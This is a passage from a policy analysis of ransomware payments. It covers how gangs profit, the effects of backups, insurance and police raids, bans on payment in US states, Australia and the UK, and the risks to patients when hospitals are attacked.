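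However, most attacks probably remained profitable. Adding Bitdefender's count for the first half of 2025 to the second-half counts in CyberMaxx's *CISO Perspective Inside the Q1 2026 Ransomware Research Report* (2026) gives about 8,300 claimed victims for the year. Chainalysis's $820 million is roughly $100,000 per claimed victim. If 24 percent of all victims paid and never appeared on a leak site, the average falls to about $75,000. Galinkin put the cost of an attack at $4,200, and even ten times that would leave a profit. Attacks that neither the trackers nor Chainalysis detected would reduce the average, but on these numbers the threshold model doesn't predict that gangs would stop.

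Gangs can also make up for a low payment rate by attacking more victims. The gang Cl0p has run several campaigns, each exploiting a flaw in one widely used program to steal data from many organizations at once, without encrypting anything. Coveware estimates that about 25 percent of more than 100 victims paid after the first campaign, in 2021, and close to 20 percent of 100 to 150 victims paid after one in early 2023. A few months later, Cl0p hit 2,000 to 3,000 organizations through the file-transfer program MOVEit, and only about 2.5 percent paid. That is still 50 to 75 payments, more than either of those earlier campaigns is likely to have produced.

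Attacking many victims does not always bring in payments, though. None of Coveware's clients paid after Cl0p's 2024 campaign, and few victims even replied after the one in 2025. Coveware thinks such attacks continue because they are cheap, not because they work well. A gang may also keep trying because one large payment would cover several failures. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that a few law firms made such large payments to the Silent Ransom Group in the second quarter of 2026, to keep client records private, that the average payment it recorded jumped to $1.9 million. The median fell to $150,000.

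The evidence doesn't support a general shift toward smaller victims. The median victim in Coveware's cases had 200 employees in late 2025, 500 in the next quarter and 750 in the quarter after. SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates* reports that the median payment in Chainalysis's data also rose, from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025. But some gangs succeed by attacking mid-sized companies. The Akira gang attacked record numbers of victims in the summer of 2025, asked for relatively little and was paid more often than average, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025).

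Coveware says that ransomware gangs often resell stolen data, but it doesn't estimate how much they earn from it. It is therefore unclear whether resale only brings in a little extra income or gives gangs a reason to attack victims who will never pay.

New gangs have clearly added to the number of attacks. TRM Labs identified 93 new types of ransomware in 2025. One group, The Gentlemen, went from 40 listed victims in one quarter to 166 in the next. Newcomers may be relying on an outdated idea of how much ransomware earns. If so, some will leave when they earn less than they expected.

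Gangs can also buy access to networks cheaply. Criminals who break into networks and sell the access received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of what gangs collected in ransoms. If the costs of an attack fall, through AI or otherwise, attacks could increase even as each one earns less.

None of this rules out a deterrence effect. Attacks might have grown faster if victims had kept paying as often as they did in 2019, but no comparable group of victims did so.

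### Backups, insurance and police raids

The payment rate can fall without victims becoming more determined to refuse. Veeam attributes two-thirds of decisions to pay to failed backups. Many victims who refuse can presumably restore their own systems, so they have little reason to pay.

Dutch data support this. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 500 attacks known to the police or to a Dutch company that helps victims recover. Victims with usable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. That difference is too large to dismiss, although the study wasn't an experiment and organizations with good backups may be better prepared in other ways.

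The same study found that insured victims paid no more often than uninsured ones but paid about 2.8 times as much. That fits the prediction that a gang can charge more when an insurer covers part of the ransom. Insured companies may also have more to lose, so insurance may not account for the whole difference.

Insurers can also reduce payments by demanding better security. BetaNews' *Ransomware insurance claims are down and ransom payments are too* (2022) reports that at the insurer Corvus, the share of ransom demands that ended in payment fell from 44 percent in the third quarter of 2020 to the low twenties by the end of 2021. Corvus's underwriters had begun to require stronger backups. Cowbell's average payment fell by about 44 percent between 2022 and 2025, which the company credits to backups and better negotiation. Trent argues that insurance sustains the ransom market, and the Dutch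 figures partly support this, but the insurers' own records suggest that a policy's conditions matter as much as the payout.

Police raids have damaged individual gangs more than the trade as a whole. In February 2024, British, American and other police forces seized the systems of LockBit, which had hit about 7,000 victims in two years. LockBit fell from first in Cisco Talos's ranking of gangs for 2024 to 35th in the next one, according to the company's *Ransomware in 2025*. Another gang, Qilin, took first place, and the number of attacks claimed by gangs reached a record. By early 2026 LockBit had recovered to fourth place on Check Point's list, with 163 victims in a quarter. The FBI also disrupted the ALPHV gang in December 2023, but the gang resumed its attacks and shut down only after collecting a ransom from Change Healthcare.

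These raids may have contributed to the 19 percent fall in Chainalysis's total for 2024. They did not immediately lead more victims to refuse, since the share who paid in Coveware's data rose from 28 to 36 percent in the quarter after the LockBit raid.

Sanctions affect payment more directly, because American companies cannot legally pay anyone on the government's sanctions list. Veeam lists the risk of breaking this rule as one reason to refuse. But a sanctioned gang can change its name, and none of these payment series records which victims refused because of sanctions.

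### What victims get for paying

Organizations that pay often recover only part of their data. In a 2025 Veeam survey, only 10 percent of those that paid got back more than 90 percent, and most got back less than half. In Coveware's cases, recovery takes eight days on average even with the decryption key. Files that were in use during the attack may be beyond repair.

Paying can still cost less than refusing. When gangs attacked two American casino companies in 2023, one reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million. Veeam warns against generalizing from these cases, because the attackers had stolen different data and disabled different systems.

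Many victims who pay face further demands. Proofpoint found that 22 percent of British organizations that paid were later extorted again. In Veeam's survey, 69 percent of those that paid had suffered more than one attack. Neither figure is paired with a rate for victims who refused, so they don't show that paying attracts more attacks. They may also miss later demands. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports that these can take months or even a year to arrive.

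Promises to delete stolen data are even less reliable. When police searched LockBit's systems, they found that the gang had not deliberately deleted any victim's data since 2022, although many had paid it to do so. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid for the records to be deleted, but a second group had samples of the data and made its own demands. Later that year, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

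A victim should compare the ransom with the harm that paying prevents. Suppose the publication of stolen data would cost a company $900,000, and the gang wants $300,000. If the gang always publishes when refused and never when paid, paying saves the company $600,000. But if it publishes 60 percent of the time when refused and 40 percent when paid, paying prevents an expected loss of only $180,000, and the company should refuse. The company may also have to notify regulators and customers whether or not it pays, which further reduces the value of preventing publication.

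When one gang breaks its promise, other gangs lose money too, because later victims have less reason to believe them. The share of Coveware's clients who paid after data theft alone fell to 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption, since it is possible for a victim to check that a decryption key works, but not that a criminal hasn't kept a copy of the stolen data.

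## Laws that ban ransomware payments

Most of the fall in ransomware payment rates happened without any law against paying. Some governments now want to lower them further by forbidding payment, at least by public bodies. North Carolina did this in 2021 and Florida in 2022, and on December 3, 2026, the British government announced a similar ban that would also cover critical infrastructure. Nobody appears to have measured well enough whether such laws reduce attacks. A ban in one state or country can't make ransomware unprofitable worldwide, so it will deter attackers only if they learn which victims it covers.

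### The first American bans

In November 2021, North Carolina became the first American state to ban ransomware payments by public bodies. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* forbids state agencies and local bodies such as cities, counties and schools to pay or "otherwise communicate with" an attacker who has encrypted their data and offered to decrypt it for a ransom. They must consult the state's information technology department instead. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* quotes a state official who said the ban has no exceptions. A task force that includes the National Guard helps victims recover and can send people to the site.

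Florida's ban took effect in July 2022. It is a single sentence in the Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023): a state agency, county or municipality "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand". The same act also requires public bodies to report a ransomware attack within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*, and to write a report afterward.

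Connell Foley's *Two States Now Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms* points out that North Carolina's law is stricter about contact with attackers. Victims who can't talk to a gang can't haggle with it, and Schelling thought this kind of restraint could strengthen a negotiator. But victims who don't intend to pay may still want to talk, to find out what the gang stole or to delay publication while they warn the people affected. The law also seems to leave a gap, since its wording describes attackers who encrypt data but not those who only steal it.

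The Pennsylvania Senate passed a bill that banned using taxpayers' money for ransoms but allowed exceptions when the governor declared a disaster emergency, StateScoop reported. A New York bill would have banned payments by private companies as well as public bodies. It would also have barred them from having anyone else pay on their behalf, which would apparently have stopped insurers from paying, according to Route Fifty's *North Carolina First State to Prohibit Agencies From Paying Ransoms* (2022).

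### Did attacks fall in North Carolina and Florida?

No published study appears to compare attacks in either state before and after its ban. The most useful figure comes from Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban*, which reports that ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina in the first half of 2022 and that none of them paid. The ten were two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency.

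The ban may well have led some of these victims not to pay. Coveware's clients paid in 41 percent of cases that year. If each of the ten public bodies had been as likely to pay as those clients, the chance of all ten refusing would have been about 1 in 200. However, public bodies in the state may already have paid less often than Coveware's clients before the ban, and a body that paid illegally would have had good reason to hide it.

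There is no matching count from before the law to help show whether the ban deterred attackers. Even with one, a modest effect would take years to detect. Ten attacks in six months is a rate of 20 a year, and if a ban cut that to 16, an analyst would need about nine years of data on each side of the change to distinguish the fall from chance. Florida's reporting rule could also hide a fall, because officials who start hearing about every attack will record more of them even if the true number drops. A fair test would also need figures from similar states without a ban, since ransomware was growing nationally.

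Critics of the bans sometimes cite an earlier pledge by American mayors, who resolved in 2019 not to pay ransomware gangs. *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won’t Help*, an online commentary, reports that attacks on towns and cities then increased. But the pledge carried no penalty, so attackers had little reason to believe it, and attacks on every kind of victim were rising at the time.

### Reporting rules, sanctions and an international pledge

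Australia considered a ban but chose compulsory reporting. Its law leaves victims free to pay, but since May 2025, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure have had to tell the government within 72 hours of paying a ransom. A British member of Parliament who proposed a similar law called the Australian system successful, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Extortion and Ransomware (Reporting)*, though a reporting law can succeed at collecting reports without reducing attacks.

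A 2022 US federal law gives operators of critical infrastructure 24 hours to report a ransomware payment. The National Governors Association's *The State of Ransomware* explains that the law left the start date to rules that the government's cybersecurity agency had to write.

Britain, like the United States, already forbids payments to gangs under sanctions. These rules depend on who receives the money, so they apply equally to a hospital and a casino. The US Treasury can fine payers even if they didn't know the recipient was under sanctions. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but its authorities didn't open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026. A victim who knows this may reasonably think prosecution is unlikely.

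In 2023 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group convened by the United States, also jointly declared that "relevant institutions under the authority of our national government" should not pay ransoms. A British minister, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*, said that 46 countries and Interpol had signed, but according to a later Home Office paper the signatories were 40 members and eight insurance bodies. The statement is not binding and does not cover private companies, which make up most of the gangs' market.

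### How Britain arrived at a targeted ban

British officials originally wanted a stricter system than the one they announced in 2026. They had hoped to make every victim report an attack and obtain a license before paying, as Martin (2026) recounts in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, opened a consultation on three measures:

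- **A targeted ban.** This would forbid ransom payments by some victims only, namely public bodies and regulated operators of critical infrastructure.
- **A payment prevention regime.** Other victims would have to tell the government before they paid. Officials could block a payment that broke the law on sanctions or terrorist financing, but they would never formally approve one.
- **Compulsory reporting.** Victims would report an attack within 72 hours and send further details within 28 days.

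Officials also considered banning all payments but found little support in industry, according to the Home Office's options assessment, *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). The general view in industry was that victims should be able to pay as a last resort. Public bodies already could not use central government funds for ransoms, so the Home Office expected the extra recovery costs of a targeted ban to fall mainly on infrastructure operators.

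The assessment put the cost of the targeted ban at about £2.1 million over ten years. That covers running the system and reading the guidance, but not recovering without paying, which could cost far more. Officials also did not estimate the benefits in money, because they could not predict how criminals would react. The £2.1 million figure is therefore little help in deciding whether the ban is worthwhile.

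In July 2025 the government published the consultation results and said it would continue with all three measures. In the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 72 percent of respondents supported the targeted ban, but only 25 percent wanted to ban payments across the whole economy. They split almost evenly over whether to allow exceptions (43 percent for, 40 against) and whether to require everyone outside the ban to give notice before paying (47 for, 44 against). A smaller share of organizations (54 percent) than of individuals (68 percent) thought the ban would deter attacks on the bodies it covered. The 233 respondents chose to take part, so the survey doesn't measure public or business opinion in general.

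That December, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the ban would have "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*. A year later, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced an "outright ban" for infrastructure operators and a ban for schools, councils and hospitals, without mentioning exemptions. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites BBC reporting that the ban will also apply when a gang has only stolen data, and that organizations that break it could face fines.

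Jarvis gave more detail the same day in a written statement to Parliament, HCWS533. Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. Victims outside the ban will have to notify the government within 24 hours of paying a ransom, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*.

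Neither document mentioned the payment prevention regime. Without it, officials will learn of a payment to a sanctioned gang only after the money has gone. A report within 24 hours may still help investigators trace the cryptocurrency, but they can't cancel the transfer.

| Place | Who may not pay | What victims must report |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State agencies and local public bodies | Must consult the state's technology department |
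| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | The attack, within 12 hours |
| Australia | Nobody, except where sanctions apply | The payment, within 72 hours |
| United Kingdom (planned) | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | The attack, within 72 hours, if medium or large; any lawful payment, within 24 hours |

None of the British measures is in force yet. The government intends to enact them through a National Security Bill. It promised more detail in a National Cyber Action Plan, due the week after the announcement.

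Britain will have trouble measuring the ban's effects unless it starts collecting reports well before the ban begins. In 2025 the Home Office estimated that private organizations would report between 858 and 13,002 attacks a year if reporting were compulsory. Existing figures also vary widely. Organizations reported 511 ransomware incidents to the data protection regulator in the second quarter of 2023 and 160 in the third quarter of 2024, so a ban introduced between those dates would have looked successful even if it had no effect.

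### Would a ban deter attackers?

The main argument for a ban, as with kidnapping, is that a law can bind many victims at once, but a national ban binds only a small part of the market. Zorz reports that participants at an early 2025 workshop held by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, said Britain probably had only a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. Suppose the share is 5 percent and the ban covers a fifth of those victims, who all obey it and used to pay as often as everyone else. The worldwide payment rate would then fall from 24 percent to just under 23.8 percent. Even a ban on all British payments would lower it only to 22.8 percent, and neither change would drive many gangs out of business.

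The ban could still protect the organizations it covers if gangs learned to avoid them. Some RUSI participants doubted this, because most attackers look for weak systems and don't single out Britain. The participants came mainly from industry, along with regulators and police, and their comments are not a formal RUSI position.

The Home Office argued that a targeted ban was unlikely to divert attacks to private companies, because attackers are opportunistic and would not move from one sector to another. The same reasoning weakens the case for deterrence, since attackers who don't notice what kind of organization they are attacking won't spare a power company because it is banned from paying.

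The Home Office says that ransomware gangs have taken the size of British data protection fines into account when setting their demands. Gangs could presumably also learn who is banned from paying, although the government does not plan to publish a list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers. The Home Office expects attacks on these organizations to continue until attackers learn that their victims won't pay.

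A gang that looks up its victim only after breaking in has already spent much of what the attack will cost. If finishing the attack would cost another $12,000 and the ransom would be $600,000, the gang should continue if it sees more than a 2 percent chance of payment. A ban would make such a gang give up only if it left the gang almost certain that the victim would not pay. Stolen data that the gang could sell would give it another reason to continue.

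If gangs become choosier, private companies are likely to suffer more attacks. Several respondents to the consultation warned of this, and some wanted the ban to cover suppliers or the whole economy. Widening the ban would leave attackers fewer British victims to switch to, but it would also affect companies that are much less able to recover.

### What a ban would cost victims

Supporters of a ban can argue that paying saves victims little. The Home Office cites international research from 2023 in which attacks cost an average of $5.06 million for organizations that paid and $5.17 million for those that refused, excluding the ransom itself. With the ransom included, those that paid probably lost more. But the two groups may have differed in other ways. Many of those that refused presumably had working backups, and a ban would matter most to victims without them. The Home Office called the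 evidence on extra recovery costs mixed.

A few organizations don't survive an attack. KNP Logistics, a British transport group, became insolvent in 2023 with the loss of more than 700 jobs, and blamed an attack three months earlier. The currency exchange company Travelex went into administration in 2020, about six months after an attack, even though it had reportedly paid a $2.3 million ransom. The pandemic was also destroying its business. These cases show how much damage an attack can do, but not how many companies a ban on payments would ruin.

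The calculation used for hostages applies here too. If an attack costs the average victim £1 million when payment is legal and £1.5 million when it isn't, a ban has to prevent more than a third of attacks before victims as a group are better off. Nobody has reliable figures for either side of that comparison. The effect would also vary widely between companies, because one with good backups would lose nothing from a ban while another might close.

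A company facing closure would have a strong motive to pay in secret. Suppose that refusing would cost it £5 million and paying would cost £1 million. If the authorities uncover one secret payment in four, the fine would have to exceed £16 million to make refusing cheaper on average. Respondents to the British consultation also worried that companies might pay through a foreign parent company. If victims hid their payments, gangs would still get their money and the police would lose the victims' cooperation.

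The Home Office replies that most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to handle an illegal payment. Large organizations also have auditors and outside lawyers, who would take a risk by helping to hide such a payment. This should make evasion harder for a city council than for a small private firm, which is one practical reason to start with public bodies.

Some respondents objected that penalties would punish the victim a second time. This objection has less force than it did in Colombia, where the court was protecting families trying to save a life. A company usually stands to lose money and data, and the state already restricts how companies spend money for many other reasons. Fines on councils or schools would come out of public funds, so some respondents suggested penalizing senior managers personally for deciding to pay.

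### Licenses, phased bans and recovery funds

One compromise between banning payments and allowing them is to require permission for large ones. A bill in the US Congress proposed barring payments above $100,000 without federal authorization, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*. The median payment that Chainalysis traced in 2025 was about $60,000, so a $100,000 limit would not affect most payments. It could still reduce gangs' income, because the largest payments make up a disproportionate share of it. Respondents to the British consultation expected gangs to react to any such limit by demanding slightly less and attacking more often.

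Officials must also decide whether to grant a license quickly, while a victim's systems are down and a deadline is approaching. If they permit payment whenever the harm is severe enough, gangs can profit by causing more harm. The Italian senators who wanted judges to release ransom money for hostages in real danger faced the same problem. Britain's payment prevention regime would have avoided this problem by blocking only payments that were already illegal, but it would therefore have done little to deter attacks on anyone else.

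Even a duty to give notice can hurt victims if the government responds slowly. *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* (2026), a commentary on the British plan, argues that the plan put under-resourced organizations at risk. It calls for a network of accredited specialists who could work with government agencies and act as quickly as the criminals. The Home Office expected its own regime to cost about £18 million over ten years, mostly to run a review service. This was almost nine times the expected cost of the targeted ban.

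Governments can also introduce a ban in stages, which gives organizations time to prepare. The Home Office suggested starting with a limited number of infrastructure operators and adding others once they had support in place. But the first stage affects so few payments that it may not deter anyone, and opponents could then cite the lack of results as a reason to abandon the plan. Announcing the later stages and their dates in advance would at least give organizations a reason to improve their backups before the ban reached them.

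The Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from companies, governments and nonprofits, could not agree on a ban in *Combating Ransomware* (2021). It recommended that governments require victims to report payments and to consider alternatives before paying, and that governments create funds to help victims recover. In 2024 the group's leaders advised against a ban for the time being and published a list of steps that governments should complete before adopting one.

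A recovery fund should lower the ransom a gang can demand, as insurance for recovery work does in the earlier bargaining model. But organizations that expect its help have less reason to pay for their own backups, so the fund would probably need to require basic security of the organizations it helps.

Britain's plan includes £90 million to give small and medium-sized businesses access to the National Cyber Security Centre's services. This should help firms that attackers might target if they start avoiding the public sector, though most of those firms will still be free to pay. The schools, councils and hospitals banned from paying will also need money for backups and recovery, but the announcement did not say how much of the government's wider cybersecurity budget they would get.

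## Hospitals and other services where delay can kill

Hospitals are the hardest case among the bodies that Britain plans to ban from paying ransoms. Patients may die while a hospital's computers are down, and they had no say in the policy. The harm grows by the hour, so attackers have good reason to doubt that a government will keep enforcing the ban. Studies of American hospitals suggest that ransomware attacks kill patients. But some of that harm comes in the first days, before a decryption key bought from the attackers could restore much, so refusing to pay probably causes fewer deaths than the attacks themselves.

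In Lapan and Sandler's model, a government breaks its pledge when the hostages turn out to be people it can't bear to lose. Kidnappers have to find such hostages, whereas a ransomware attack on any general hospital endangers many people like this, and some gangs seem to exploit this deliberately. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries and describes a shift from stealing hospitals' data toward disrupting treatment, which puts more pressure on the victim to pay.

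The review found that two groups of patients were especially vulnerable. For people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, a delay of minutes or hours can be decisive. People with cancer or diabetes depend on computers for ongoing treatment and can decline quickly without it. At one cancer service, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy fell by 63 percent at first. The review lists 316 harms, but 184 of them come from Reddit posts that the researchers could check for relevance but not for truth. The list is therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm that can occur than of how common they are.

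### Deaths in attacked hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on deaths. It links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier version, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and returned to normal within three weeks.

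Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, so simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading. The researchers therefore measured the gap in death rates between these two groups, both at attacked hospitals and at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state. At the hospitals that were not attacked, the death rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher for patients who were there on the day of the attack than for recent patients whose stay had ended. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was about 4 points. The extra 1.2 points is the estimated effect of the attack, and it rises to 1.3 after adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment.

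About 3.7 percent of patients in this comparison died in hospital, so the attacks raised the death rate by about 34 percent. A second comparison, with hospitals that gangs attacked later, gave an increase of 38 percent. The margin of error is wide, from about 11 to 57 percent for the first estimate. In the appendix, Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, and the estimates fell only slightly, though one became only marginally significant.

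Straw and colleagues estimate that 74 ransomware attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over six years, or about one patient per attack and one a month. The full toll is probably higher because this estimate excludes patients without Medicare.

However, the earlier version found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may already have been close to death, or the attacks may have kept dying patients in hospital longer. The increase could also be real but too small to detect in the broader measure.

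British evidence on whether the WannaCry attack of May 2017 increased hospital deaths is mixed. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions fell by about 6 percent at infected National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England, but found no difference in deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that those WannaCry affected had a higher mortality index that year. Security researchers halted WannaCry within a day, so it is unlikely to explain a difference over a whole year. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised their mortality.

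### Patients sent elsewhere

Attacks also affect nearby hospitals, which have to take patients that the attacked hospital turns away. On May 1, 2021, ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, recorded what happened at two emergency departments nearby:

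| Measure | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time to a scan for suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

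Some of the increase probably had other causes, because visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack ended. Ambulance arrivals during the attack were 35 percent higher than before it, but only 23 percent higher than afterward. Staff scanned suspected stroke patients as quickly as before, even though there were far more of them.

Straw and colleagues cite a more alarming study, by Pham and others, of people who had cardiac arrests outside hospital and went to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. Chance may account for part of the fall, because 4.5 percent is one patient in 22 and a few hospitals see few such cases during a single attack.

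Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients who were already in neighboring hospitals. This is compatible with Pham's result, because a crowded emergency department endangers someone in cardiac arrest more than someone already on a ward. Rural patients may be worse off, because the nearest working hospital is four to seven times farther away for them than for city patients. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a project that will measure the harm at rural hospitals and those serving poor communities.

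### How much of the harm a ransom could prevent

These studies compare hospitals affected by an attack with other hospitals, or with the same hospitals at other times. None compares hospitals that paid with hospitals that refused, so the studies estimate the harm of an attack rather than the harm of refusing to pay. The harm of refusing is only the part of the attack's harm that paying would have prevented.

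Suppose that an attack disrupts a hospital for six weeks and leads to ten deaths: four in the first week, two in the second and one in each of the other four. If paying would restore the hospital after two weeks, it would save four lives, so a ban on payment would have to prevent at least 40 percent of attacks to avoid adding deaths. If paying would end the disruption only one week sooner, it would save one life, and the ban would have to prevent at least 10 percent.

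Paying a ransom is unlikely to help a hospital much in the first week, when hospitals turn away the most patients. In Coveware's cases, recovery takes eight days on average even with a decryption key, and the victim must first contact the gang, bargain and arrange payment. Paying could still help a hospital that faces months of disruption because its backups have failed.

### Ireland, Change Healthcare and Synnovis

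The victims of three large attacks made different decisions about whether to pay. They also differed in size, preparation and the damage they suffered, so their recovery times alone can't show the effect of paying.

| Attack | Decision | What the attackers did next | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | Refused | Supplied a key for nothing after six days | About four months to decrypt every server |
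| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Paid about $22 million | Stolen data survived, and a second group demanded money | Weeks for the main services, months for others |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | Refused | Published stolen data | Several months |

A gang called Conti attacked Ireland's public health service and disabled all of its clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. The Irish government refused to pay. Conti handed over a decryption key anyway, but still threatened to publish patients' data.

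Ireland therefore received what a ransom normally buys, but paid nothing. Paying on the first day would have shortened the recovery, which took about four months, by six days at most. Even six days could matter for some patients. Straw and colleagues cite a report on five cancer patients whose radiotherapy the attack interrupted, and the interruption risked giving their tumors time to regrow.

But the Irish case doesn't show that refusing is safe, because another gang might not have handed over the key. The health service copied its data to offline tape only periodically, so without the key it might have lost some records for good.

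The attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes insurance claims but does not treat patients, stopped pharmacies and hospitals from billing insurers. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid the ALPHV gang about $22 million, partly to protect patients' data. ALPHV then shut down, and the hacker who had carried out the attack complained that the gang had kept the whole ransom. In April a second group, RansomHub, said it had the data and demanded another payment.

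The ransom didn't bring a quick recovery either, and the company rebuilt much of its technology from scratch. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that hospitals that received emergency funding because of the attack took in an average of 66 percent less Medicare revenue over the first six weeks than in the same weeks a year earlier. These were probably among the worst-affected hospitals, since they had applied for help. Most of them received more in relief than they had lost in revenue. When the main harm is missing income, a government can replace the money without paying the attackers.

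Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, did not have that option. After the Qilin gang attacked it, hospitals postponed operations and could not match blood for transfusions as quickly as usual. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death. Health-ISAC (2025), which shares information about threats to health care, says the attack contributed to the death of a patient whose test results were late.

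Of the three cases, Synnovis offers the strongest argument for paying, because it refused and disruption continued for months. A working decryption key might have let it restore some services by late June, but it would still have had to make sure that the intruders were gone and that its machines gave correct results. Whether paying could have saved the patient who died depends on when the test results were needed. If that was in the first week, a key would probably have come too late.

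### Would an exemption attract attacks?

An exemption for life-critical services would let a hospital pay when it has no other way to treat its patients. Gangs would also learn from it which victims are still allowed to pay. Hospitals have been known to pay since at least 2016, when Hollywood Presbyterian, a hospital in Los Angeles, paid attackers $17,000 after they shut it down for ten days.

The effect of an exemption depends on whether gangs choose their victims. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, a study of American hospitals, found that attacked hospitals were larger, more often profitable, and more likely to provide trauma and emergency care than others. This pattern could arise because gangs deliberately target rich and desperate victims, or simply because large hospitals have more employees who might open a deceptive email.

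As more direct evidence, McGlave and colleagues cite documents showing that major ransomware groups, such as Trickbot, intentionally targeted health care during the pandemic. WannaCry, by contrast, spread to British hospitals without being aimed at them.

If gangs choose victims carefully, a ban on ransom payments could protect hospitals, and exempting them would expose them to more attacks. If gangs attack whatever they can get into, a ban would prevent few attacks and an exemption would attract few additional ones.

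A gang that breaks into a hospital by chance can still look up the rules on ransom payments before it encrypts anything. Once it is inside, even a small chance of payment can justify finishing the attack. If the government allowed payment in one hospital attack out of ten, a gang demanding $1 million could expect $100,000 on average.

The same calculation undermines a ban with no exemption. Such a ban requires a government to let patients die when a payment might save them, and even a slight doubt that it will do so gives a gang reason to attack. Discussing exemptions in December 2025, Jarvis said he didn't want people to face "an invidious choice between a hospital shutting down or going to jail", Infosecurity Magazine reported. The concern is reasonable, but a gang could infer from the remark that the government would give way.

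Courts could also create an exemption that the legislature left out. Colombia's Constitutional Court excused families who paid to save a life, and a hospital manager who paid to reopen an intensive care unit could make a similar argument.

### Emergency waivers

A waiver is a narrower exemption that allows payment case by case. In Britain's consultation, supporters of exceptions mainly cited threats to life, critical services and national security. One respondent quoted by the Home Office wanted exceptions to be "tightly regulated and require high-level approval". Others would allow payment only after a victim had tried every other way to recover.

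That last condition would limit the number of payments but also delay them. A hospital might need weeks to confirm that its backups had failed, and by then a decryption key would prevent much less harm. A waiver granted on the first day could save more lives, but officials would have to decide before they knew whether the hospital could recover by itself, so they would probably approve some unnecessary payments.

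A waiver, like a license that depends on the severity of the harm, could encourage gangs to do more harm. A gang that had locked only a hospital's billing records would have reason to attack its laboratory or intensive care unit as well. Officials could reduce this incentive by refusing waivers to victims of deliberate attacks on patient care, much as the Italian senators proposed for kidnappers who injured a hostage. But that would deny help to the patients in greatest danger.

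A minister may be better placed than a hospital manager to decide on a waiver. The manager may face only one attack, while the minister has to consider how a payment would affect every other hospital. However, a minister has to answer to voters while patients are dying. Israel's Shamgar committee wanted to take hostage negotiations away from the prime minister, who faces similar pressure.

Deciding in secret could encourage other gangs less, because they wouldn't learn that the government had given in. But the gang that was paid would know, and its members may later work with other gangs. Secrecy also makes it harder for Parliament and the public to find out whether a rare exception has become routine.

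### Recovery teams and backup standards

Governments can also make refusing to pay less harmful by sending experts to restore hospitals' systems. Unlike a waiver, this gives attackers nothing. In the British consultation, 79 percent of respondents thought that tailored support after an attack would help organizations comply with a ban. WiredGov's proposed network of accredited specialists could provide some of this support, and North Carolina already sends teams to public bodies. But even a good team can't recover data that nobody backed up, and it needs time to reach the hospital and learn its systems.

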